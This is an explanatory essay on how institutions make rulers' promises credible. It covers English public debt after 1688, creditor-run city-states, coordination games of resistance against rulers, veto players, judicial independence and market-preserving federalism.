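North and Weingast argue that lenders were safe because Parliament could veto a default. Cox replies that nobody can veto a default when the money has run out. A veto stops someone from acting, but a government can default by doing nothing. Suppose the interest on a loan is 100 and the tax set aside for it brings in 80. The king and Parliament must agree on a new tax to raise the other 20. If either refuses, the lenders are not paid in full, and the other cannot prevent it. Cox notes that the taxes set aside for loans often fell short in this period.

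His argument does not cover a king who has the money but would rather spend it on something else. In that case, the need for Parliament's assent still protects lenders. The fund of 1698 also reduced the danger Cox describes, because a lender no longer depended on the yield of a single tax.

In a serious shortage, however, lenders depended on Parliament to vote more taxes, and no court could force it to. Murrell points out that no Act of Parliament ranked above any other, so a simple majority in both houses, with the monarch's assent, could repeal any part of the settlement. The power to break promises had passed from the king alone to the king and Parliament together. Pincus and Robinson therefore put less weight on the rules than on the Whigs who came to dominate the government.

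## Did credibility come from checks on power or from creditors in power?

North and Weingast thought lenders were safer after 1688 because the king could no longer act without Parliament. But landowners held most of the seats in both houses, and they had little obvious reason to protect lenders. Few of them had lent to the government, and many paid a land tax that went to those who had. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, accepts that extra checks help on average, but argues that a veto protects lenders only if whoever holds it wants the debt paid.

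### When another veto changes nothing

Stasavage's model divides a country into owners of land and owners of capital, and treats government bonds as the only form of capital. Legislators decide how much to tax each group. A default counts as a sudden tax on capital, which bondholders cannot escape once they have lent their money.

Suppose a land tax pays all the interest on the debt. A country gentleman pays £100 a year in tax and receives £20 in interest, so a default would leave him £80 a year better off. A merchant pays £20 and receives £100, so he would lose £80. If merchants hold most of the seats in a single house, the debt is safe without any other check. If gentlemen hold most of the seats, the debt is not safe, and adding a second house of gentlemen changes nothing, because the members of both houses would gain from a default. A second veto player (a person or body that must agree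 to any change of policy) helps lenders only if its interests differ from those of the first.

If the merchants control only the second house, they will reject any bill to cancel the debt. But, as Cox argued, a veto cannot stop a default when the money runs out. The merchants need both houses to be sure of passing a new tax in a shortage.

They can manage with one if a bank that the lenders own handles the government's revenue. The bank can hold back money until the government pays, so a refusal to vote new taxes paralyses the government as well as hurting lenders. The gentlemen could try to pass a law stripping the bank of this power, but the merchants can block it.

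France tried a national bank without such a veto. In 1716 the Regent, who ruled for the young Louis XV, let the Scottish financier John Law found one. Law needed the Regent's favour to keep it open, and from 1719 he issued far too many banknotes. Prices in Paris rose by 70 percent in about a year, which wiped out much of the real value of the government's debts.

### Whigs, Tories and the price of loans

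Financiers and merchants held only about a seventh of the seats in the House of Commons, too few to protect the debt by themselves. Stasavage argues that they protected it through the Whig party. Most Whigs owned land, but they needed the financiers' votes to secure toleration for Protestants outside the Church of England, a Protestant on the throne and war against France. In return, they voted to pay the debt. The rival Tory party opposed both the growing debt and the land tax that serviced it.

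A bargain like this needs party discipline, since a Whig landowner could take the financiers' votes on religion and then vote against the land tax. Whig leaders could exclude rebels from the party's clubs and influence the choice of candidates. In the surviving records of Commons votes, more than 85 percent of members never crossed party lines. The Whig majority of 1708–10 even raised the tax on land, which most of its members had to pay.

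If lenders relied on the Whigs, the price of credit should have changed when the Whigs lost power. In 1710 Queen Anne replaced her Whig ministers with Tories, who then won a landslide in the Commons. Bank of England shares fell by 20 percent between July and the start of November, and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. In 1711 it converted its unpaid navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company and offered the holders no other repayment. The Whigs held a majority in the Lords until the queen created twelve Tory peers in 1712. A veto gives lenders little protection if the sovereign can pack the body that holds it. After the Whigs regained both houses in 1715, interest rates dropped substantially.

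Stasavage also compared 31 interest rates on government loans from 1690 to 1730, allowing for inflation, the amount borrowed, lottery prizes and the general decline in rates. The rate was about one percentage point lower for each house the Whigs controlled, so a switch from Tory to Whig control of both houses would cut it by about two points.

The sample is small, and the comparison does not control for war. Britain had been at war since 1702, so the outbreak of war cannot explain the rise in 1710, but peace in 1713 probably explains part of the later fall. Lenders may also have feared the Tories because many people thought a Tory government made it more likely that James II's son would take the throne and repudiate every debt contracted since the Revolution. Whatever made lenders trust the Whigs more, the constitutional checks on the Crown cannot explain why its credit got worse in 1710,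 because they were the same late that year as they had been a year earlier.

### Assemblies that preferred default

In 1576 the French Crown called the Estates General, the national assembly, to ask for new taxes, partly to pay the *rentes*, annuities that it had sold through the city of Paris since 1522. Most holders lived in Paris, but most deputies came from the provinces, and they refused the taxes. Stasavage (2015) recounts in *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt* that they suggested a desperate king could take half of the *rentes*, tax his financiers or sell church land. The assembly could refuse taxes, and it used that power against the king's creditors.

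In 1715, with the Crown again close to bankruptcy, the duke of Saint-Simon advised the Regent to call the Estates General. Thomas Sargent and François Velde consider the Regent's refusal a missed chance to make French promises credible. But Saint-Simon wanted the meeting because he expected the deputies to choose default over new taxes and so spare the Regent the blame. The Regent defaulted without them, so we cannot know whether they would have made that choice.

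The National Assembly of 1789 is harder for Stasavage to explain, because it voted to honour the old monarchy's debts even though it contained few bankers. The revolutionaries then printed money to pay for their wars. By August 1794 prices in Paris were rising by 60 percent a month, and the bondholders' claims had lost most of their value.

### Why merchant cities borrowed first

England and France are only two countries, and they differed in many ways. A wider comparison is possible because European cities began selling long-term annuities in the early thirteenth century, about three hundred years before monarchs did so on any scale. Many of these cities were city-states, which governed themselves with little or no interference from a prince.

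Stasavage (2007), in *Cities, Constitutions, and Sovereign Borrowing in Europe, 1274–1785*, tested whether constitutional checks, city-state government or the two together best explained which states could borrow, and at what rate. He found strong support for the explanation based on city-states and the merchant power that went with them. He found less support for the idea that checks helped in every type of state, though they seemed to make city-states especially credible. In later work on thirty-one states between 1250 and 1750, he estimated that a city-state paid about two percentage points less in interest than a larger state.

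A small territory helped because delegates could meet often. In larger states, assemblies could usually refuse a tax, but they met too rarely to monitor how the king spent the money. Castile's urban elites bought royal bonds and dominated the Cortes, yet never gained control of spending. In 1598 Castile still paid over 6 percent on its long-term debt, while Genoa paid 3 percent.

Frequent meetings would not have helped lenders if other people had controlled those meetings. Merchants bought annuities as a safe place for their profits from risky long-distance trade. They also held many seats on city councils, which often reserved a fixed number for each social group. They therefore had creditor representation, meaning that people who lent to the government shared in its decisions.

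Nearly all the assemblies that met frequently were in city-states, so comparing states cannot separate the effect of an assembly from the effects of other differences between city-states and larger states. Stasavage therefore looked at changes within cities. From the early fourteenth century, craftsmen and other groups rebelled against merchant rule in several of them. When Simone Boccanegra took power in Genoa in 1339, his government burned the list of the state's creditors. In Basel in 1402, a rebel leader proposed going house to house to destroy the annuity holders' documents. Some revolts led to new rules that gave merchants fewer seats but left the council's powers intact. If checks alone had reassured lenders, these rules should have made little difference to them.

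Cities paid much lower interest rates, by about 4.7 percentage points, when merchants held more than half of the council seats. The estimate rests on 73 observations, each covering half a century, and compares each city with itself while allowing for changes common to all of them. An economic crisis might have both driven out the merchants and frightened lenders. Stasavage used city populations to check for this, and the result barely changed, but population is a rough guide to a crisis that may have lasted only a few years.

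The same evidence helps answer the objection that city-states were simply richer. In the interview *Small States, Big Credit?*, Stasavage told Novak and Slauter (2012) that large states had rich cities too, and that some city-states kept borrowing cheaply after their economies stagnated. A city's credit also worsened when its merchants lost power, though its economy was otherwise unchanged. He admitted that for some states his data on what assemblies could do were closer to educated guesswork.

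### How creditors ruled

Genoa's lenders did not have to rely on seats in the government. In 1407 the republic founded the Casa di San Giorgio, an association of its creditors that lasted until 1805. Fratianni (2006), in *Debito pubblico, reputazione e tutele dei creditori*, describes how it protected them:

- The republic signed over particular taxes, and San Giorgio collected them and paid its shareholders from the proceeds.
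- An assembly of 480 shareholders set the rules. Eight Protectors, who had to own many shares themselves, ran the association.
- San Giorgio had its own courts, which could punish tax evasion with death.
- From 1539 the republic could not impose a new tax without the Protectors' consent.

Genoa could not easily default by failing to vote a tax, because its lenders already had the tax money. The arrangement survived many revolts before 1528, when leading families agreed to share power. After that, the same families ran both the state and the lenders' association. Ten of the association's 65 Protectors of 1585–94 later became doge, the republic's head of state.

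Between 1522 and 1598, bonds issued in Naples, which belonged to the king of Spain, paid on average 5.35 percentage points more than San Giorgio's shares. Changes in the exchange rate were too small to explain the gap, so Fratianni attributes it to the risk of default. Rates in Genoa were lower than in most of Europe even before 1570 and after 1620, outside the period when the economic historian Carlo Cipolla thought American silver had made credit cheap there.

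The comparison with Naples understates one of the risks that Genoa's lenders took. From 1420 San Giorgio paid a variable dividend, so shareholders received less when taxes brought in less. The lenders also forgave debts in bad times, as when San Giorgio gave up its duties on grain and wine for at least three years after the plague of 1656–57. They could see the state's accounts, so they could tell real hardship from an excuse.

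In Holland, the lenders sat in the government. Town councils chose their own new members, and the merchants on them often bought the province's debt. Eighteen towns each had a vote in the provincial assembly, while the nobility and the countryside shared one. The historian James Tracy called control by men heavily invested in the debt "the real genius of the Netherlands system of borrowing". By the early seventeenth century, the Dutch Republic was borrowing at about 3 percent.

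### Who paid for cheap credit?

The people who governed these cities held the debt, but everyone else paid much of the interest. Most of the money came from taxes on goods, which took a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. Britain also came to rely more on these taxes. Robert Walpole, who led the Whig government from 1721, won over Tory landowners by lowering the land tax and taxing goods more. Customs and excise duties rose from 33 percent of tax revenue in the war that followed the Revolution to 72 percent between 1714 and 1742.

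The historian Heinrich Sieveking thought San Giorgio had impoverished the Genoese state for private gain. Fratianni replies that its shareholders accepted low returns and often helped the republic. This is good evidence that they did not overcharge, but taxpayers outside the ruling families still had no say in how much Genoa borrowed or who would repay it.

Lenders who set their own terms may also be tempted to pay themselves too much. In *Risky institutions*, Chilosi (2014) found that parliaments made little difference to interest rates on public annuities in early modern Italy. He also found signs that republican oligarchs may have earned significant markups where creditors had a constitutional role. The first finding supports Stasavage's doubts about checks, but the second suggests that creditor rule did not always make borrowing cheap.

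Stasavage also suspects that merchant oligarchies kept out newcomers with better methods, so their cities became "rentier republics" that lived on interest while their economies stagnated. He had not yet tested this idea when he proposed it.

### Do democracies borrow more easily?

In the nineteenth century, many European governments became answerable to parliaments, and many countries gave more men the vote. If checks on power reassure lenders, parliamentary government should have lowered interest rates regardless of who could vote. Stasavage tested this with yearly bond yields from eleven countries between 1789 and 1913. Parliamentary government was associated with lower yields where fewer than half of adult men could vote, enough to bring a country from 6 percent to about 5 percent in the long run, but with higher yields where more than half could vote. The evidence for the increase is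 stronger than for the decrease, which is not statistically significant when he compares each country's yields with Britain's.

Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast argued in 2003 that democracies should have an advantage in borrowing because they limit what their leaders can do. Studies of recent decades at first found no such advantage. Sebastian Saiegh examined eighty developing countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that democracies paid about the same interest as autocracies and rescheduled their debts more often. Candace Archer, Glen Biglaiser and Karl DeRouen found that credit agencies rated democracies no higher than autocracies.

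Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh (2012), in *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type*, object that a study of ratings leaves out every country that never got one. If each country is counted once a year from 1987 to 2003, the two main agencies rated 67 percent of democracies and only 17 percent of autocracies. The autocracies they rated were unusual and included oil-rich kingdoms and big emerging economies such as China. Inflation in the rated autocracies averaged 8 percent, against 28 percent in the rated democracies. If autocracies need such strong finances to enter the market at all, comparing the ones that enter with the average democracy hides the disadvantage of being an autocracy.

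Beaulieu and colleagues assume that a country seeks a credit rating only if it expects one good enough to make borrowing worthwhile. They estimate each country's chance of having a rating and use it to correct their estimate of how democracy affects the rating itself. Democracies were more likely to have a rating in every version of the analysis. They also received better ratings in most versions, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for income per person in the ordinary way. The researchers think this control is unfair because democracy may be part of why a country is rich. When they removed the part of income that they attributed to past political institutions, the advantage returned.

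The advantage in ratings therefore depends on how much of a country's wealth one attributes to its politics. The advantage in access is better supported, though some countries may have lacked a rating because their governments had little wish to sell bonds, not because lenders turned them away. Neither result shows whether lenders value checks or sympathetic voters. Stasavage points out that democracy combines limits on leaders with a wider electorate, and that voters who own no bonds may prefer default to higher taxes.

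## How can subjects punish a ruler no court can reach?

A ruler who commands the army can dismiss a parliament that refuses a tax and collect it anyway. If no court can punish him for this, only his subjects can. They have to act together, and each will act only if he expects enough others to do the same, so resistance is a coordination problem. The barons of Magna Carta tried to solve it by swearing in advance to join the twenty-five. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) uses a game between a sovereign and two groups of citizens to give a general account of when subjects can solve it.

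### A ruler and two groups

The ruler moves first and can leave both groups alone, take from both, or take from one and share the proceeds with the other. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. Resistance is costly and succeeds only if both join in. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) tests a version of this game in which a seizure costs the victim 6 but brings the ruler only 3, because half is destroyed. If he takes from one group alone, he gives 1 of the 3 to the other. Resisting costs 1.

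Suppose he takes from group A and shares with group B. Compared with being left alone, the groups fare as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither resists | −6 | +1 |
| Only A resists | −7 | +1 |
| Only B resists | −6 | 0 |
| Both resist | −1 | −1 |

B does better by standing aside, whatever A does. A knows this and gives in too. If the ruler had taken from both groups, each would rather have paid 1 coin to resist together than lost 6. He prevents that joint resistance by giving B a single coin.

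B may think differently if the game goes on indefinitely. Suppose everyone expects that once either group gives in to a seizure, the ruler will take from both in every later period and nobody will resist. If B stands aside, it gains 1 today and loses 6 in each period after that. If it joins A, it pays 1 today and the ruler leaves it alone afterwards. It joins if

−1 ≥ 1 − 6δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 1/4. A ruler who foresees this leaves both groups alone, as long as a failed seizure would cost him something.

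But the same groups can end up in a much worse outcome. If B expects the ruler to keep taking from A alone, B gains 1 in every period by standing aside and has no reason to resist, however patient it is. Both outcomes are self-enforcing, and the payoffs do not determine which one a country gets.

### What a written limit adds

To defend each other, the groups must agree on which acts call for resistance, but they may not do so on their own. Landowners might think imprisonment without trial worth a rebellion but care little about a special tax on merchants, while merchants think the reverse. The ruler can then do anything that only one group objects to.

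A constitution can solve this by serving as what Schelling called a focal point, an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it. If it forbids both the imprisonment and the tax, and everyone knows that everyone else knows this, each group can infer that the other is likely to resist either act. The limits need not be the ones either group would have chosen. The ruler still has the army, but he now has reason to expect both groups to resist him if he breaks either rule.

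Weingast applies the theory to the Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II drove Whigs out of local office with Tory support. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and leading men from both parties invited William to intervene. The Bill of Rights listed James's offences and declared them illegal. Murrell finds that most of the Bill's measures were not new. This counts against the idea that novel rules bound the Crown, but it does not weaken Weingast's account, because Whigs and Tories could still learn from a list of old rules what they would both resist.

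Religious law can do the same. *Missing Discussions* (2024) notes that divine law may fix a 10 percent tax on particular goods without fully specifying how the ruler may spend the money. Subjects would then easily recognise overcharging but find misspending much harder to detect.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends this reasoning from constitutions to law in general. In Hadfield and Weingast's account, a recognised institution decides which conduct is wrongful, and ordinary people, rather than police, do the punishing, for example by refusing to deal with the wrongdoer. Each person will take on this burden only if others are likely to do the same, so the rules have to be public, clear and stable enough for people to predict one another's judgments. A court without police can therefore still hurt a ruler by informing his subjects that he has broken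 the law.

### The game in the laboratory

Cason and Mui had students play the game for money in groups of one leader and two responders, using neutral labels that hid what the game was about. Few leaders tried to take from both responders for long. In the first ten periods, joint resistance defeated 69 percent of such attempts. After that, 95.5 percent of seizures targeted only one responder, as the theory predicts.

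Repeated play protected responders only weakly. Even when the same three people met repeatedly, leaders preyed on one responder at least half the time. Weingast had shown how subjects could use the past to decide whom to help, but leaders can also use it to decide whom to punish. Cason and Mui looked at eight-period games in which the leader kept preying on responders. In nine of these games, only the favoured responder had resisted the first seizure, and in eight of those nine the leader preyed on that responder next. When the experimenters shuffled the responders' labels each period, so that the leader could not tell who had helped the victim, favoured responders resisted more often.

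Private, non-binding messages between the responders considerably helped them coordinate resistance. It mattered most that the favoured responder told the victim they meant to resist, and such statements coordinated resistance better than a record of past resistance did. This supports the view that expectations about what other people will do are the main obstacle. However, the test conditions favoured resistance, since the leaders could not read the messages and joint resistance always succeeded.

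### Officials who drag their feet

A ruler also needs people to carry out his orders. Cox described how Parliament restrained the king by punishing his ministers. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn show that officials may hold back from obeying even while nobody can punish them, if they fear what will happen once the ruler has gone.

In one model, the ruler chooses a policy and his officials choose how hard to work on it. An official who carries out an illegal order may face trial or dismissal if the ruler later loses power. The ruler is more likely to lose power if his officials do little for him, so each official's risk depends on what the others do.

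In Dragu and Polborn's numerical example, officials put an effort of 2 into a legal order. An illegal order has two stable outcomes, and in both, each official does best by doing what the others do. If all the officials work hard, their effort is 1.876 and each has about a 3 percent chance of punishment. If they all drag their feet, their effort is 0.592 and the chance is about 84 percent.

Suppose policies are measured on a scale of harshness, the law allows anything up to 1.8, and the ruler's ideal is 3. His payoff is the officials' effort minus the distance between the policy and his ideal.

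| Ruler's order | Officials' response | Ruler's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (legal) | Full effort | 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 |
| 3 (illegal) | They work hard | 1.876 − 0 = 1.876 |
| 3 (illegal) | They drag their feet | 0.592 − 0 = 0.592 |

The ruler obeys the law only if he expects officials to be slow to carry out illegal orders. The penalties are the same in both illegal cases, so only officials' expectations of one another explain the difference. A well-known human rights law can shift those expectations, just as a constitution can for Weingast's citizens.

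The limit has to be sharp. If officials work hard on any order up to 2 and reduce their effort only beyond that, the ruler does best to order exactly 2, which gives him 1.876 − 1 = 0.876 and lets him break the law by a small amount without being punished.

Dragu and Polborn point to the Arab uprisings of 2011. Rulers fell in Tunisia and Egypt, where soldiers did not use force against the crowds, but held on in Bahrain and Syria, where soldiers did. Punishment after a regime falls can be quick or very slow. Greece began prosecuting soldiers and police within two years of its return to democracy in 1974, while many convictions in Chile and Argentina came more than twenty years after military rule ended. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated democracy, constitutional stability, and the rule of law*, add that a law-abiding successor will not enforce a predecessor's unlawful acts.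 An official who expects such a successor has less reason to comply, because any reward the ruler promised him may not outlast the ruler.

### Do voters defend the rules?

In a democracy, subjects can punish a ruler by voting against him, which is much safer than rebelling. But most of the people whose votes could decide the election are his own supporters. They are in the position of group B, and the theory works only if they turn against a leader whose policies they like.

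Experiments suggest that many voters will not punish politicians who violate democratic principles. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom had taken positions that violated those principles. Only a small fraction of voters put the principles first, and strong partisans were less likely to do so. Gratton and Lee (2022), in *Liberty, Security, and Accountability*, summarise this research as showing that voters value democratic norms but will trade them for economic policies they prefer. If anything, surveys probably overstate voters' commitment to these norms, because respondents give up nothing by rejecting an imaginary candidate.

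Gratton and Lee describe how the governments of Viktor Orbán in Hungary, Jarosław Kaczyński in Poland and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey infringed free speech, civil rights and the rule of law, to different extents. Governments of this kind pressed officials for favourable information and threatened news outlets with lawsuits or the loss of state advertising. They seldom used force and usually kept to the letter of their constitutions. Many voters continued to support them. Kaczyński's party, Law and Justice, won a larger share of the vote in 2019 than in 2015, and Orbán's Fidesz took 49 percent in 2018, eight years after coming to power.

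In Gratton and Lee's model, voters in a crisis may choose a government that breaks the rules because it can protect them better. Once in office, it controls what they learn, so they may keep it after the crisis has passed. Tighter limits on the executive can backfire, because they make law-abiding governments less effective, which makes rule-breaking ones more attractive. The model poses a serious problem for Weingast's explanation, in which citizens can see violations and lose by tolerating them.

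Later elections removed the ruling party from power in two of the three countries. In October 2023 Law and Justice again won more votes than any other party in Poland, but its opponents together won a majority in parliament and formed a government. In April 2026 Hungarian voters removed Orbán after sixteen years, with most of his opponents backing a single new party. In Turkey, the authorities jailed Erdoğan's strongest rival, the mayor of Istanbul, in March 2025, and large protests that spring did not win his release.

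The two defeats show that opponents can coordinate late, but they are weak evidence that voters were punishing breaches of the constitution, since people also had economic reasons to want a change. The handovers fit the theory better, because governments that had bent many rules still gave up power when they lost. Refusing to leave office would have been an obvious breach, while pressure on a newspaper is easy to disguise or excuse.

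### Can the theory be wrong?

A theory with two stable outcomes can seem to explain what happened in any country. Once we know whether a ruler respected the constitution, we can simply infer whether his subjects were ready to defend it.

It is not easy to tell whether penalties curb abuse by officials by comparing countries. Dragu and Polborn point out that a country with harsher penalties may have more abuses than one with milder penalties if its officials happen to expect hard work from one another. A researcher who found this pattern might wrongly conclude that penalties do not matter.

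The best defence of the theory is that it also makes testable predictions about what will happen when circumstances change. It predicts that rulers will prey on one group at a time, and that resistance will rise when the favoured group can safely say it will join in. Both happened in Cason and Mui's experiment. The theory also implies that this kind of punishment can't reach some rulers, and we can often identify them in advance.

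Subjects cannot restrain a ruler by withholding their work if he does not need it. In Dragu and Polborn's example, the ruler obeys the limit because he loses only 1.2 by obeying, but would lose 1.408 in effort if his officials dragged their feet. If effort did not matter to him, he would order 3 whatever his officials thought of it. Subjects also cannot rally against a violation they have not noticed, so a ruler who can hide what he does may escape punishment.

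Joint resistance also needs a fair chance of winning. In Weingast's game with a δ of 0.5, if the ruler responds to a failed revolt by taking from both groups at once and for ever, B will join only if the revolt has at least a two-in-three chance of success. A, which is already losing 6, would accept a one-in-twelve chance, but it cannot win alone. A ruler who grows stronger therefore stops fearing resistance from the favoured group long before his victims become unwilling to fight.

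Even certain punishment may come too late. Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, assumes that citizens can coordinate perfectly and always remove a ruler who raises taxes after the goods have been produced. He finds that the threat of removal still does not restrain a powerful leader, who can collect the higher tax before he falls. In Bandeira's account, a constitution restrains the ruler by giving legislators a reason to block him beforehand, because those who oppose him have a chance of taking his place.

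The voting rule affects how many members the ruler must bribe or repress. In a house of 101 members that decides by majority, he must bribe 51 to get his tax or repress at least 51 opponents to impose it. If the house had to be unanimous, he would need to bribe all 101, but he could instead repress a single dissenter.

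## When do veto players, separated powers and federalism hold?

A ruler who needs a legislature's consent can try to bribe or repress its members, but he may also be able to win them over. How far he can go without force depends on how many people or bodies must agree and how much their aims differ. The political scientist George Tsebelis set out this theory in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). It is easiest to follow with a single policy that can only go up or down.

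A king has promised mill owners a tax rate of 20 percent. Each veto holder accepts a new rate only if it is closer to his preferred rate than 20 percent is.

| Who must agree (preferred rate) | Rates that can replace 20 |
|---|---|
| King (40) | Between 20 and 60 |
| King (40), house (26) | Between 20 and 32 |
| King (40), house (26), second house (30) | Between 20 and 32 |
| King (40), house (10) | None |

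Suppose a king acting alone would double a tax. A house with a veto would limit the increase if it preferred a rate of 26 percent, and would prevent it if it preferred 10 percent. If there are two such houses, one preferring each rate, the 26 percent house adds no further constraint because its preference lies between the king's and the other house's. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed".

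The same vetoes also keep bad policies in place. If a 20 percent tax is closing the mills and the house wants to cut it to 10, the king will refuse. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that many vetoes tend to preserve high deficits in countries used to them, such as Italy, and low deficits in countries such as Switzerland or Germany. He does not judge whether this stability is good, since that depends on what it preserves. When governments cannot change policy, they may fall, and judges or officials may start making policy themselves.

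Europe offers a rough test of the theory. For years, ministers from the member states had made decisions unanimously. After the Single European Act took effect in 1987, they could decide many questions by a large majority, and the member states completed their single market within five years. But the states had agreed to the new rule because they wanted that market, so the rule alone does not explain its completion.

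### When keeping a promise takes a new law

The mill owners only need things to stay as they are. Others rely on promises that the government must act to keep, such as a pension that needs a new vote of money every year. Suppose that three bodies must approve any law, and that each independently has a 10 percent chance of wanting to break a given promise. If breaking the promise takes a law, all three must agree, and the chance of that is 0.1 percent. If keeping it takes a law, any one of them can break it by refusing to approve the law, and the chance that at least one will is about 27 percent. With a single body, the risk would be 10 percent in both cases.

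More vetoes therefore make the first kind of promise safer and the second kind less safe. English debt when revenue fell short, which Cox discussed, was an example of the second kind. The United States had the same problem in the autumn of 2025, when Congress failed to agree on new funding. Much of the federal government shut down for 43 days, and many employees worked without pay until it reopened.

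### Ambition against ambition

A veto is also useless if its holder will not use it. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, addressed this problem in essays he wrote in 1788 urging Americans to ratify it. *The Federalist 48* warns against relying on "parchment barriers", meaning written boundaries between the branches of government. Virginia's constitution had such boundaries, but its governors and judges depended on the legislature for their pay. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, complained that the legislature had decided cases that belonged to the courts. In Pennsylvania, official inspectors found that the legislature had violated the right to trial by jury and altered judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed.

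Madison's remedy in *The Federalist 51* was to give officials both the means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A president who lets Congress take over his office loses power himself, so he will use his veto. Madison thought the legislature would be the strongest branch in a republic, so he wanted to divide it into two houses, chosen in different ways. Dividing power between the states and the national government would give people a "double security".

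The argument assumes that officials care about the power of their own branch. A senator whose career depends on the president's party may gain more by helping the president than by defending the Senate. Tsebelis points out that if American parties were fully disciplined, the country would have only one veto player whenever a single party held the presidency and both houses. Because the parties are looser than that, he counts three veto players, whose aims move closer together under one-party control. In the example of the three bodies, one-party control therefore raises the chance that all three agree to break the same promise above one in a thousand.

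### Why tolerate independent judges?

Madison expected judges with permanent posts to lose any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them, but a ruler who could dismiss or ignore them still needs a reason to leave them alone. One reason is that independent courts make his own promises easier to believe, as North and Weingast argued about England. Another is that he may need their protection later.

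Madison made an early version of this insurance argument. He reasoned that even strong factions, unsure how long their strength would last, would come to want a government that also protects the weak. Mechanick (2026), in *The paradox of power*, applies it to limits on government in general. Parties that expect to take turns in power can all gain from limits that protect them in opposition more than they hinder them in office.

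Suppose that when the party in office controls the courts, it gains 10 per term and its rival loses 14. Suppose also that once either party takes control, each will do so whenever it governs. With a discount factor of 0.9, a governing party that expects to win half of all later elections would gain 10 now but then lose an average of 2 per term, a loss worth 18 today, so it leaves the courts alone. If it expects to win 60 percent, it would gain in later terms too, so it takes control. The dividing line is about 54 percent. The insurance works only if both parties expect to win less than this share, which requires close elections. If the party out of office loses 20 instead of 14, the line rises to 63 percent.

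The legal scholar Mark Ramseyer used this reasoning in 1994 to compare the United States with Japan, where one party had governed almost without a break from 1955 to 1993. He argued that Japan's rulers had little fear of losing office, so they influenced judges by controlling their careers. John Haley, another scholar of Japanese law, disputes that Japanese judges were so dependent. More recently, Mexico's governing party and its allies won a landslide in 2024, then changed the constitution so that voters would elect judges and all sitting federal judges would have to stand for election or leave. The party said this would end corruption in the courts. The timing fits the insurance theory but does not rule out the party's explanation.

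### Federalism that protects markets

Regional governments can restrain a national ruler too, if he cannot easily take back their powers. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argues that federalism helped protect markets in both England and the United States. He later listed five conditions for this "market-preserving federalism" in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism* (2007):

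- There are at least two levels of government, each with defined powers.
- Regional governments have the main responsibility for regulating their own economies and providing local services.
- The national government maintains a common market, so that goods, workers and money can move between regions.
- Every government faces a hard budget constraint, meaning that it must live with the financial results of its decisions and cannot expect a rescue.
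- The national government cannot change this division of powers on its own.

If one region overtaxes its mills, investors can build new ones elsewhere. Competition for investment restrains regional governments, while the division of powers keeps the national government from imposing the same bad policy everywhere. Trade barriers weaken this competition because they make it harder for businesses to leave.

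Regions also need to benefit from growth. If a country pools all its tax revenue and divides it equally among 23 provinces, a province that raises an extra peso gets back about four centavos. Nineteenth-century American states kept nearly all the extra revenue they raised, whereas Mexican states kept about 23 percent in 1995 and Russian cities about 10 percent.

Weingast counts England from about 1700 to the mid-nineteenth century as federal in practice, though not in law. The United States is a clearer case, because its Constitution secured a common market among states that had been putting up trade barriers. China is the hardest to explain, because its economy had grown by about 9 percent a year for fifteen years without democracy, independent courts or secure private property. Weingast, Qian and Montinola, in *Federalism, Chinese Style* (1994), attribute this growth to local governments'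 new control over their economies, which they say made the reforms hard to reverse. From 1981 to 1992, provinces kept an average of 89 percent of additional tax revenue.

They admitted that China did not adequately police its common market and had not yet made local autonomy secure. The second weakness soon mattered, when a 1994 tax reform raised the central government's share of revenue from about 22 percent to 56 percent in a single year. The system survived, as local governments still had broad economic powers and growth continued, but the reform showed that the centre could rewrite an important part of the bargain. Investors may have relied less on limits to the centre's power than on its interest in growth, which is closer to Olson's stationary bandit.

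Weingast concedes that we know too little about what makes the fifth condition hold. One common answer is the party system. If national leaders control the parties, they can make local politicians give up their powers. Carlos Salinas, Mexico's president from 1988 to 1994, removed more than half of the state governors. If local leaders control the parties, they can make the national government pay local governments' debts, as in Brazil in the late 1990s.

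### When the centre cannot refuse a rescue

Debt is a problem because a national government's promise not to rescue a region is time-inconsistent. Suppose a province cannot repay 20, and its default would cost the whole country 30 in failed banks and closed schools. Even if the national government has sworn never to help, it now does better to pay. The province can foresee this when it borrows, so it has less reason to be careful. Weingast blames free-spending regions and the federal bailouts that followed for the hyperinflation in Argentina in the 1980s and in Brazil in the 1990s.

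In *Hamilton's Paradox*, Rodden finds two arrangements that can prevent this. The centre can credibly refuse a rescue if regions raise much of their own revenue, as American states do. In the early 1840s Congress declined to take over the states' debts, and eight states defaulted. If the centre controls most taxes, it can instead limit how much the regions borrow. Brazil and Germany fall between the two, because their regions depend on shared revenue but can still borrow. In *Achieving Fiscal Discipline in Federations* (2004), Rodden concludes that any government allowed to borrow should control the taxes that back its debt.

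Rodden's findings qualify Weingast's case for dividing power. Regional autonomy makes it harder for the central government to break promises to investors, but regions with enough influence over the central government can make it break its promise not to bail them out.

### Whom does a constitution bind?

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster argued that it is often misleading to compare a constitution to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast, a comparison he had helped make popular in 1979. Ulysses bound himself, whereas the writers of a constitution usually want to bind other people, such as their rivals or later majorities. A society also has no single will, and there is nobody outside it to hold it to its decision, as the crew held Ulysses to his.

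The English settlement of 1689 supports Elster's view, since Parliament drew up the limits on the king. William accepted them partly because he needed money, so he did bind himself to some extent, but his successors inherited the limits without choosing them. The insurance argument also fits, because each party accepts limits on itself mainly to get limits on its rival.

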